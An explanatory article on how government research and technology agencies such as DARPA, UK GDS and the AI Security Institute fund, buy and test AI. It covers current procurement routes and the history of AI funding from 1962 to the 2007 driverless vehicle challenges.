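# The role of government research and technology agencies in AI development and procurement

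## What these agencies are and how public money reaches AI

Government research and technology agencies are public bodies that pay for AI research, build AI tools, buy AI products and test AI models. They have shaped the field since 1962, when a US defence research office began to fund it. Legislators set rules for what companies may do, while officials in these agencies decide which research problems to fund, which software to buy for civil servants, and which dangers to test new models for.

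For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked Congress for $2.8 billion for AI research, spread across departments from agriculture to veterans' affairs, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The council describes this money as a complement to industry investment. The priorities include shared datasets, test environments and security, which a single company has less reason to pay for.

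### Research, digital service and testing bodies

A research agency funds or performs research. The best-known one in AI is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since 2025). DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers, who serve fixed terms, choose and fund teams in universities and companies.

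The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) is a digital service agency, a central team of engineers and designers that builds public online services, buys parts of them and sets standards for other departments. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, is a testing body. Its staff examine AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and for weaknesses in their safeguards.

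Each agency works within a mandate, the task and powers that a statute, an executive order or a minister's decision gives it. DARPA may pay for a prototype but cannot oblige the Army to buy it. GDS may build a service for a department, but the department stays responsible for the policy behind it. The AI Security Institute started without legal power to demand a model or delay its release, so it depends on developers' consent. American testers are in a similar position, because President Trump's executive order of June 2026 only encouraged developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts specified 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

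In September 2026 Trump also ordered US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order changed names but not the law or the technology.

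### From basic research to a fielded system

The Pentagon codes its research funding by type of work, and most of the codes follow the stages from idea to equipment. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists eight. In basic research (6.1), scientists look for new knowledge with no product in view. In applied research (6.2), they direct it at a type of military problem, and in advanced technology development (6.3), they build something that works in a demonstration. Prototypes come next (6.4), followed by engineering of the full system (6.5) and later upgrades to systems already in service (6.7). The other two codes cover management (6.6) and software pilots (6.8).

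The later stages cost far more. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025) lists a research spending request of $179 billion for fiscal 2026, including about $20 billion for the first three codes together, $40 billion for prototypes and $67 billion for upgrades to systems in service.

The Army's dedicated AI lines are tiny by comparison: $7.0 million for basic research, $13.7 million for applied research and $20.5 million for advanced technology (6.3), in total about a third less than the year before. No line in the Army's prototype category has AI in its name. The Army's AI prototypes tend to sit inside programmes for particular vehicles or aircraft, whose managers decide how to contract for them and test them, as Courtney (2026), a US Navy lieutenant, explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. A researcher with a good result at 6.3 therefore has no obvious next budget line,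 and has to persuade a programme manager whose main concern is the vehicle or aircraft to take on the work.

Contractors call the gap between the laboratory and a military system "the valley of death", according to the trade paper Defense Daily. Much of the gap exists because a research office pays for the prototype, but the buyer is usually a military service, which drew up its budget a year or more earlier and may not have set aside money for the result. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon's research and engineering office has no legal authority to certify the services' budgets, so it cannot refuse to approve a budget that omits its priorities.

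The Washington Times (2026), drawing on GAO's work, reports that the research and engineering office led the prototyping of a system to help commanders coordinate attacks across the services, but the system then languished. The Air Force is now set to take over the prototype, while the Army develops its own command system.

GAO wants the office to have the missing authority. The Army, Navy and Air Force replied that this "would restrict autonomy to an unacceptable degree", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Their objection is reasonable, since they must staff and maintain whatever they buy, while the research office does not have to. But in their reply they proposed no other way to get a finished prototype into a budget.

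Some prototypes stall because their technology was not ready when work began. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes on a Pentagon fast track began with immature technology, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). Many were below level 6, roughly the prototype stage, on the scale engineers use for technology readiness. Budget habits make this worse because programme offices have a reason to commit money quickly, before another programme takes it, and GAO complains that they often measure success by money spent.

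### Five ways of paying

Agencies have five main ways to pay for AI work. The rights in the table are the usual US ones, and individual agreements vary.

| Form | Who specifies the work | Who owns the result | How fast it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The researcher, within a theme the agency sets | The recipient; the government keeps a free licence to use inventions | Months of review, then years of work |
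| Ordinary procurement contract | The agency, in a written requirement | Usually the supplier; the government's rights grow with its share of the development cost | Days or weeks from an existing price list, many months for a custom system |
| Other transaction agreement | Agency and company together | Whoever the two sides agree on | Often some months quicker to award than a custom contract |
| Prize | The agency sets the goal and the scoring; entrants choose the method | Usually the entrant | By a fixed deadline |
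| In-house salaries | The agency's own staff, with the users | The public; US federal employees' work has no domestic copyright | At once if the team exists, slowly if the agency must hire |

With a grant, the agency pays for effort and takes the risk that the idea will fail, whereas with a prize it pays only for a result and losing entrants bear their own costs. The agency can still support entrants; Courtney reports that those in one Navy AI challenge could use government datasets. Officials can also direct grants to a subject without writing a specification. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the budget office 30 days to find grant money for applicants who develop AI that detects software flaws. The same order tells the government's personnel office to widen a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, which would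 meet a related need with government staff.

### How an other transaction agreement works

The Pentagon has come to prefer other transaction agreements for software. These are US contracts outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases. Congress gave DARPA the authority to use them in 1989, for research only, and later extended it to the whole Pentagon, to prototypes and to production. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) describes negotiators who start with a "blank sheet of paper". A company that sells mainly to private customers can bargain over its intellectual property and avoid setting up a special accounting system for the government. Intellectual property terms and accounting requirements are common reasons for such firms to stay away from defence work.

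An official who wants a prototype this way must first meet one of four conditions, which PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects* sets out from the statute:

- a "nontraditional" contractor (roughly, a firm that does not usually work for the Pentagon) or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors
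- at least a third of the cost comes from outside the federal government
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement

The official should hold a competition where practicable, and the agency and company then write the terms. If the agreement exceeds $100 million, a senior official must also declare in writing that it is essential to the project's success. If it exceeds $500 million, it must be essential to national security, and Congress must have 30 days' notice. If the company won its place in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may then buy the product in quantity without a new competition. In principle, this helps companies cross the "valley of death" between a prototype and large-scale purchases.

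Nobody knows how many prototypes go into production. Pentagon spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, of which about $2 billion was for production. But many prototypes go into production under ordinary contracts, and the Pentagon does not track those reliably. GAO checked 48 ordinary production contracts that the Pentagon had listed as successors to prototypes and found that only seven were.

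The evidence on speed is better, though anecdotal. Space Force officials told GAO that using an agreement cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five months. Yet ten of the 18 weapon programmes GAO studied had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts for production, largely because those contracts give officials a clearer view of a contractor's costs.

The agreements have not guaranteed a good product either. The Army signed a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets from Microsoft, which counts as a nontraditional contractor. The Army later cut back the programme, and GAO reports that nearly 10,000 headsets will go into storage because they do not meet soldiers' needs.

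*Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (Kwastel and Murphy, 2026) goes further and proposes a new authority for buying finished commercial products. Kwastel and Murphy, who work for MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, point out that in 2025 the defence secretary made other transaction agreements the default for a large class of software purchases, although the statute still ties them to research or prototypes. The case for using such agreements seems weaker for finished products than for prototypes. As Kwastel and Murphy acknowledge, the ordinary rules already include quick, simplified procedures for commercial goods, and an agency that buys a finished product has less to negotiate.

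### Security authorisation

After buying a system, a US agency needs an authority to operate before it can use it. This is a senior official's signed decision to accept the risk of running the system on a particular network. Before the official signs, staff classify the information the system will handle and choose security controls to match, such as who can log in and where the data is stored. An assessor then checks the controls, and monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. For cloud services, a government-wide programme called FedRAMP lets one agency reuse security evidence that another has accepted, though each agency still signs for its own use. These security checks are separate from test and evaluation, which assesses how well the system does its job.

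Authorisation takes three to six months or longer across the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to Courtney. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the latest AI models be available to the department within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Courtney objects that such a board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have arisen, and wants a permanent process for one service to accept another's approval. Even within the Army, permission to run a tool on the office network does not cover devices in the field. Some repeated review is sensible, because a device that soldiers carry faces threats that an office server does not.

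### One tool, three routes

Suppose a Pentagon personnel office wants a tool that summarises long case files for its officials.

When the tool is developed through research funding, a research agency first announces that it will fund work on summarising long documents, and a university team submits a proposal. Reviewers judge the science, the agency awards a grant, and two or three years later the team has a paper, some code and good scores on public test documents. Officials cannot use the software yet, because the team has never seen a real case file and the grant does not cover technical support. The agency therefore signs an other transaction agreement with a company, which turns the code into a prototype and tests it with a few dozen caseworkers. If they find the summaries accurate, the tool goes through security authorisation. The personnel office then has to find money for it in its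 own budget, and many projects end at this stage.

Engineers on an in-house government team start by watching caseworkers read files and asking what they need from a summary. Within weeks, the engineers build a rough tool that sends each file to a commercial language model on a cloud service the department has already authorised. They compare its summaries with ones that caseworkers wrote, looking for invented facts and missed dates. Lawyers check that the model's supplier may handle personal records, a security official approves the tool, and the team releases it to one office before the rest. The government owns the code but pays to use the supplier's model, and the tool will get worse if the department stops paying the people who maintain it.

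Buying a licence is the quickest route when a suitable product exists. The office compares suppliers on an existing government contract, settles whether the supplier may train its models on the files, and orders accounts. If the product is already authorised for that network, officials may have it in weeks. Testing is the weak point, because the office did not see the tool being built and the supplier's own scores may come from documents quite unlike personnel files. Pentagon test policy, as Courtney describes it, requires government test data that are independent of the contractor's training data. The personnel office would therefore have to set aside some of its own files, have caseworkers summarise them, and score the product's summaries against theirs before paying. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaces the model behind the tool, which can happen several times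 a year.

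## 1962 to 1979: defence research money founds AI, then is cut

Private money paid for the workshop that gave AI its name. In 1955 the mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky joined Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM in asking the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on thinking machines at Dartmouth College. The foundation gave them $7,500. The military was already funding some early AI work, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. The Air Force, for example, paid for most of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic.

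These efforts were small. At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky started their AI project in 1957 with "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", in return for supervising some graduate students. Industry was losing interest, and around 1960 an internal IBM report strongly opposed broad support for AI.

### The Information Processing Techniques Office

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) opened its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962. The Pentagon wanted better computing for command and control, the work of gathering reports from forces and sending them orders. The office's first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, took a much wider view of the job. In his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", he wrote that he had recorded his own working day and found that most of his "thinking" time went on clerical tasks such as looking things up and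 plotting graphs. He wanted machines that would do this work in conversation with their users, at a time when most programmers handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for the result. He told ARPA that AI was central to its mission because advanced command systems would depend on it.

Licklider and his successors gave large sums to a few laboratories and mostly let the people who ran them choose what to work on. MIT's Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to use one computer at once, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Its AI spending each year was roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. Stanford became another centre after McCarthy moved there in 1963, and it used a larger award in 1965 to upgrade its computers and start five team projects. Newell, whose group at Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon) also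 benefited, recalled that nothing like this support "had been in our wildest imaginings".

The arrangement suited a field in which nobody knew which problems were hard. A group could start on language, discover that it needed a better way to represent knowledge, and work on that instead without asking for a new contract. The laboratories also trained students who later staffed other universities. But ARPA concentrated its money on MIT, Stanford, Carnegie and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and at least nine other universities had less. Because the awards had so few stated objectives, a laboratory also had little evidence to offer if someone in Washington asked what the Pentagon had got for its money.

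### What the money bought: Shakey

In 1966, Charles Rosen's group at SRI set out to build "automatons capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment". The robot they built, Shakey, was a wheeled cabinet with a television camera. It moved slowly around a few indoor rooms and pushed large blocks.

Even this required the group to write a planning program, STRIPS, which stored each action as a list of conditions that had to hold beforehand and a list of facts the action would change. To go through a doorway, for instance, the robot had to be at the door, and afterwards it would be in the next room. Given a goal, STRIPS looked for an action that would achieve it, treated that action's conditions as new goals, and worked backwards until it reached an action the robot could take immediately.

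Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael devised the A* search method for choosing routes. It scores each partial route as *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the distance covered so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance left. It always extends the route with the lowest score. They proved that if *h* never overstates the true remaining distance, the method finds a shortest route. Programmers still use A* in games and route planning.

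Shakey was therefore a good use of money as research, but a poor one as a military automaton. The National Research Council concludes that SRI's work on planning and machine vision has lasted, but that the group drew heavy criticism once its funder's expectations changed.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Those expectations changed partly because of the Vietnam War. Many in Congress had come to think that the military had too much influence over American universities, and in November 1969 Congress passed Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment to the defence authorisation act. The amendment barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". A year later Congress softened the test to require only a "potential relationship", as judged by the defence secretary.

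The strict wording was short-lived, but officials kept acting as if they might have to defend each project. Some military support for basic research fell quickly, and several of the Pentagon's basic programmes in computer science moved to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. Members of Congress asked why the military was paying for programs that played chess and draughts.

The amendment was only one cause of the tighter regime. Lawrence Roberts, who became head of the Information Processing Techniques Office in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which made the spending visible and meant he had to justify it to the Pentagon and Congress. Researchers felt constrained, with some reason, because they now had to write interim reports and produce more tangible results in return for their funding. However, the money going to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford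 did not "even diminish much", according to the National Research Council.

### Speech Understanding Research

In 1971 Roberts started a programme with a specific target, which Licklider's awards had lacked. He wanted a computer that could understand continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised against the attempt. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had already complained in print of "mad scientists" and "untrustworthy engineers" who thought such a machine possible. Roberts's own advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to set a more modest target.

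Under the final specification, a system had to:

- accept continuous speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room and through a good microphone
- handle 1,000 words, within an artificial grammar and a narrow subject
- misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences
- respond within a few times the length of the sentence, on a computer running 100 million instructions a second

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and hoped to follow it with five more. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). The word "understanding" in the programme's name reflected a theory that the machine could succeed by using grammar, meaning and context to work out what the speaker must have said, since the sound of a word is often ambiguous. *A Framework For Speech Understanding*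 (Paxton, 1977) used the term for systems that emphasised such constraints.

Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, compared the results in a 1977 review. The third column below shows the average number of words that a system's grammar allowed at each point in a sentence, which is a rough measure of how hard its task was.

| System | Vocabulary | Possible next words | Sentences understood |
|---|---|---|---|
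| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 1,011 | 33 | 95% |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 1,011 | 33 or 46 | 91% or 74% |
| HWIM (BBN) | 1,097 | 196 | 44% |
| SDC's system | 1,000 | 105 | 24% |

SDC had meant to combine its system with SRI's language software, but the joint version never got as far as a test.

Harpy's error rate of 5% was half the permitted maximum. Its designers had compiled every sentence the grammar allowed, with the likely pronunciations of each word, into a single network of sounds. To interpret a recording, Harpy traced paths through this network and at each moment kept only those that matched the sound best. Limiting the network made the search fast, but it also meant that Harpy could not recognise ordinary English sentences that its grammar left out.

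Harpy appears to have met the specification as written. The advisers had expressly allowed an artificial grammar, and Harpy handled requests to a document-retrieval system from five speakers, men and women. But the advisers had not specified how restrictive the grammar could be. Harpy's grammar allowed 33 possible words at each point instead of 1,011, which removed much of the difficulty. HWIM had to choose among about six times as many words as Harpy, so its much lower score does not prove that it was the worse recogniser. Nobody could rank the contractors' systems fairly, because they had used different subjects, grammars and test sentences.

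The National Research Council says the dispute arose because DARPA had not settled the details of testing at the start. Some of DARPA's own managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without going on to the second five years. Licklider recalled that it had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". When DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers agreed the tests with researchers beforehand.

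The programme's most commercially useful result came from an approach its theorists had not expected. James Baker, a Carnegie Mellon student, had built Harpy's predecessor, Dragon, around the statistics of which sounds and words tend to follow one another. He and Janet Baker later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released a dictation program for continuous speech with a 23,000-word vocabulary. Anyone judging the programme in 1976 could not have counted this result, because it came more than twenty years after the original work, with spells at IBM and an Exxon subsidiary and more DARPA contracts in between.

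### The Lighthill report

British AI depended on a civilian funder, the Science Research Council. By 1971 the council was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and the group at Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for an outsider's view. Lighthill charged for 39 days' work. The historian Jon Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?* that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so his report was less independent than it looked. Agar also traces the report's criticisms of AI to Lighthill's lifelong conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems.

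The council published the survey with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues. Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation (category A), computer models of the brain and nervous system (C), and "building robots" (B), which was supposed to connect the other two. He also put chess programs and programs that conversed about toy blocks in B. He thought that A and C had made respectable if disappointing progress, that B had largely failed, and that without B there was no single field of AI to fund.

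Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among 10 options at each of 12 steps faces a trillion possible sequences, and faster computers barely help, because every extra step multiplies the number by ten. Programs avoided this problem only when people supplied a great deal of knowledge about the task. Chess programs, for example, had reached the standard of an English county club player by combining fast calculation with a scoring formula drawn from human expertise. Lighthill concluded that general-purpose problem solving was as remote as ever.

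Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for basic research, which sought the general principles of intelligent behaviour and had produced most of the ideas that A and C relied on. He argued that building robots was worthwhile because it showed researchers what they had overlooked, such as how messy visual information was when a machine had to deal with a real scene instead of a tidy description. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, he said, and finding ways round it was the point of their work. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared a robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers use to test theories of flight but do not mistake for the science itself. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' papers but had not asked for their opinions. McCarthy wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*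 that anyone who took the three categories seriously would immediately lose touch with most AI researchers.

Unlike some contributors to the symposium, Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. He thought "artificial intelligence" was a pernicious label for a mixed set of activities, though he accepted that the A* theorem was one general principle the field had found. Even Sutherland thought much British work was about seven years behind the American laboratories, and advised against spending £1 million on it immediately. He wanted five to seven years of generous support for a few able people, with a PDP-10 computer to work on.

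Lighthill's forecasts covered the 25 years to 1997. That year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, using very fast search and a scoring formula that experts had tuned. Lighthill had described much the same method, but he was far too pessimistic about how good it could get.

### How severe was the "winter"?

AI research continued at some English universities after the Lighthill report, although the usual account is that governments lost faith in AI in the early 1970s, withdrew their money and froze the field. Wikipedia's *AI winter* says the report led to "the complete dismantling of AI research in England", but it also lists Essex and Sussex among the universities where work went on. The decline was still severe. The council's confidence in AI stayed low for almost a decade, and by 1979 Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff. Personal quarrels at Edinburgh also contributed.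 Lighthill maintained in 1982 that his report had helped AI there to flourish by letting the university sideline Michie, but that seems generous given how small the department had become. The next large British effort grew out of a review meeting in September 1982.

In the United States, research funding was redirected more than it was cut. After Lighthill's report, the Pentagon set up a panel that included prominent AI researchers to assess DARPA's programme. The panel raised some of the same doubts as Lighthill, and its findings reached George Heilmeier, a former industrial research manager who went on to run DARPA. The agency then shifted funds from robotics to work with a stated military use, which hurt SRI badly. The AI researcher Saul Amarel, however, denied that Lighthill had any effect in the United States.

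The American cuts are hard to quantify because the National Research Council's chapter on AI gives yearly federal totals only from 1984. The chapter also relies more on published histories and interviews with heads of AI centres than on the agencies' own records, and those interviewed had reason to remember public funding as indispensable. Still, the field's private origins and IBM's retreat support a narrower claim that seems right. AI did not originate with defence money, but that money turned a handful of small projects into a discipline when companies would not fund the work.

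The two countries probably differed partly because the United States had more funders. DARPA paid for most American AI research, but researchers could also apply to NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. NASA gave an early grant for DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds and that Lighthill himself praised. British university researchers had one main funder, and when it lost confidence in AI, they had few other places to apply.

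## 1983 to 2007: large programmes, scored tests and prizes

In October 1983 DARPA published a ten-year plan, called Strategic Computing, to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It spent just over $1 billion on the programme, according to accounts it later released to the historian Alex Roland. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is the fullest history of the programme. DARPA commissioned the work and then withdrew its support. An official reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. The historians never got the full access to records they had been promised, but former employees gave them many papers from garages and attics.

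### Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who ran the Information Processing Techniques Office, believed that chips, computer architecture and AI software were all ready for rapid improvement, and that DARPA should advance them together. He drew the programme as a pyramid, with shared services such as chip fabrication at the base, followed by microelectronics, computer architecture, AI and, at the top, military applications. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted products with deadlines. He had to get the money from Congress, where members were worried about Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

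The published plan contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timelines, although they implied opposite ways of working. Kahn expected to learn which applications were feasible as chips and programs improved, while Cooper wanted to choose the applications first and direct the research towards them.

There was one application for each military service, an arrangement "intended to appeal to the military services", as Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of the history, puts it:

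- For the Army, an Autonomous Land Vehicle would drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km an hour, reconnoitre a target and report back.
- For the Air Force, a Pilot's Associate would monitor the aircraft, assess threats, revise the mission plan and respond to spoken requests.
- For the Navy, battle management software would track the readiness of the fleet, compare its strength with an enemy's and draft plans.

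All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The planners thought the land vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and a computer that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision system would need to run at least 10 billion instructions a second, while computers at the time ran 30 to 40 million. The computer also had to fit in the vehicle and draw less than a kilowatt.

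The land vehicle was meant to use the results of the AI research, but DARPA signed the contracts in the wrong order. The aerospace company Martin Marietta began building the vehicle in 1984. Some of the university and company teams that were to supply its vision software had no contract until August 1985, so Martin's engineers bought what parts they could off the shelf. At the first public demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed about a kilometre of paved road at a slow walking pace.

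Road-following was much harder than DARPA and Martin had expected. Mud on the tarmac, shadows, repair patches and the glitter of polished pebbles under a low autumn sun all caused the Army vehicle to make errors. One program worked only on flat ground, and its replacement handled hills but failed on bends. DARPA kept adding demonstrations, and the engineers spent so much time rehearsing for them that outside researchers had little chance to test their own ideas on the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon asked for money to build a cheaper one and converted a Chevrolet van, Navlab, which travelled at ten centimetres a second with graduate students on board. DARPA eventually cancelled the Army vehicle, but Navlab and its successors kept running.

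The Navy had the most success. Its developers set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data the headquarters received, and improved the software as officers used it. By the late 1980s, two of the five planned expert systems were in regular use. The Pilot's Associate produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it.

Roland and Shiman blame the failure to reach machine intelligence on what they call connection. Each layer of the pyramid needed results from the layer below, and researchers could not produce breakthroughs on schedule. They could write an expert system for a particular job, but not a general one that worked across many. Management was also erratic. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had brought in to organise the programme, all left within months of one another in 1985, and budget cuts followed. Roland and Shiman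 count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme.

The difficulty of the problems probably explains the missed goals better than bad management does. Speech recognition went through the same cuts and staff changes and still met or exceeded its 1983 goals, while computer vision did not. By 1989 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to the speed of speech.

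DARPA gradually shifted funding to very fast parallel computers, where progress was easier to demonstrate, and let the programme lapse in June 1993 without publicly assessing its results. Roland and Shiman think Congress should require a post-mortem whenever it funds research on this scale.

### Did DART repay the investment?

The best-known success from the programme's last years is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped military staff plan the movement of troops and equipment. Staff had to work out which ships and aircraft were available, how to load and route them, and where hold-ups would occur. Doing this by hand took days or weeks. DART cut the time to hours, so planners could compare several plans. In 1990 the military used it to plan the move of VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

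People often say that DART repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook attributes the claim to DARPA and describes the spending as 30 years of investment. In another version, the savings matched that spending only by 1995, four years after the war. Roland and Shiman write only that DART "is said to" have justified the AI spending of the Strategic Computing years, and they do not say who said it.

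None of these accounts shows the calculation. A proper estimate would start with what the move would have cost under the old methods, then separate the contribution of the AI from that of DART's databases, since planners would have gained something from having their data in one place even without the AI. DARPA also had an interest in a favourable answer. DART was clearly useful, and moving an armoured corps is expensive enough for the savings to have been large, but the agency's claim about repayment remains unproven without the figures.

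### The common task method

DARPA's speech managers had a better way of showing results. In the 1970s the agency had been unable to rank Harpy against its rivals because each team had used its own test. From the mid-1980s researchers increasingly worked on a shared task with a single score. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the approach to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA. It usually works as follows:

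1. The funder chooses a task, such as transcribing spoken questions about flights, and settles with researchers how to score it.
2. An organisation collects recordings and pays people to transcribe them. It gives most of the material to every team and holds back the rest.
3. Once the teams have built their systems, a neutral tester sends them the held-back recordings without the transcripts. They return their systems' output by a deadline.
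4. The tester scores all the output with the same program.
5. The teams meet, compare scores and explain their methods, so that a good idea from one laboratory soon turns up in the others.
6. The funder sets a harder task, with new recordings.

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's output with a human transcript, the reference, in the way that gives the fewest errors. It then counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

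WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller says "show me all the morning flights from Boston to Denver", which is ten words, and the system returns "show me all morning flights from Austin to Denver now". The system has deleted "the", substituted "Austin" for "Boston" and inserted "now". The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. Because insertions count, a system that produces enough extra words can score above 100%. The rate also counts all errors equally, although deleting "the" does no harm here and substituting "Austin" would give the caller flights from the wrong city.

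The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, was the neutral tester in DARPA's speech programmes and still runs such tests. Its paper *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022) describes a contest, open since 2020, in which a system must decide whether a particular person is speaking in a recorded telephone call. NIST took the calls from parts of two collections that had never been released, and it publishes the rankings. According to the paper, the tests should measure the state of the art and give researchers a common place to try new ideas.

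Funders had good reasons to trust these test results. NIST was not selling a speech recogniser or competing for the research contracts. Because the test was hidden, a team could not memorise the answers or choose the recordings on which its system did best. An official who knew little about acoustics could see which contractors were improving without relying on their own claims, and contractors had trouble explaining away bad scores.

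The tasks quickly became harder. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)(Invited Talk)* (2013) credits DARPA and National Security Agency programmes with driving much of the progress, from an artificial thousand-word task to reasonably accurate dictation on any subject by the mid-1990s. Systems then moved on to news broadcasts and ordinary telephone calls. According to *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010), one of the hardest tasks was Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations full of hesitations, half-finished words and corrections.

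Word error rate also takes no account of speed, although DARPA's 1971 specification had included a limit on response time. In DARPA's main business-news test of 1994, the system described in *Speech Recognition by Composition of Weighted Finite Automata* had a 60,000-word vocabulary and got only about 10% of words wrong. But it took some 500 times as long as the speech itself, so a minute of audio needed more than eight hours of computing.

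The method soon spread to machine translation, document search and the Message Understanding Conferences, where programs extracted facts from written reports. It met stronger objections there. *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation*, a critique from the mid-1990s, argues that the conferences rewarded shortcuts. Because judges scored only the finished task, a team could do well by writing patterns for the phrases common in one type of report, without anyone learning much about understanding language in general. A researcher with a promising new component also had to build a whole system around it before anyone could compare it with others.

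Scored tests may favour small improvements to methods that already work. In speech recognition, the basic statistical approach hardly changed during the 1990s, while the models built on it became increasingly elaborate. This was still worthwhile for funders, since accuracy kept rising and everyone could check it. Scored tests suit problems that researchers can already attempt and measure, but are much less help in deciding what to attempt next.

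### The driverless vehicle challenges

DARPA went back to driverless vehicles in 2004, this time offering a prize. Congress had authorised it to award prizes in 1999, and had later set the Pentagon a goal of making a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA left the design to the entrants and scored them on whether their vehicles completed a course with nobody on board or at the controls, and how fast they did it.

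| Year | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | About 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | 15 | None | Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, about 7.4 miles | $1 million, unclaimed |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, one of them outside the ten-hour limit | Stanford's Stanley, 6 hours 54 minutes | $2 million |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a disused air base | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon's Boss, about 4 hours 10 minutes | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

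All but one of the finalists in the 2005 race got further than Sandstorm had in 2004. Stanley used lasers to find safe ground just ahead and a learning program to find similar ground further off in the camera image. This let it drive faster than it could have with lasers alone. The task was easier in one important respect than the one DARPA had set in 1983, because the organisers gave each team a detailed list of satellite coordinates to follow. In 2007 the vehicles also had to obey traffic rules, park, and deal with one another and with cars driven by people.

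A race is a less reliable test than a set of recordings. Stanley beat Sandstorm by about eleven minutes, after another Carnegie Mellon vehicle lost its lead because of engine trouble. Development also cost more than the prize money. Universities and sponsors paid for most of the early work, and in 2007 DARPA gave some teams up to $1 million each for development before the race.

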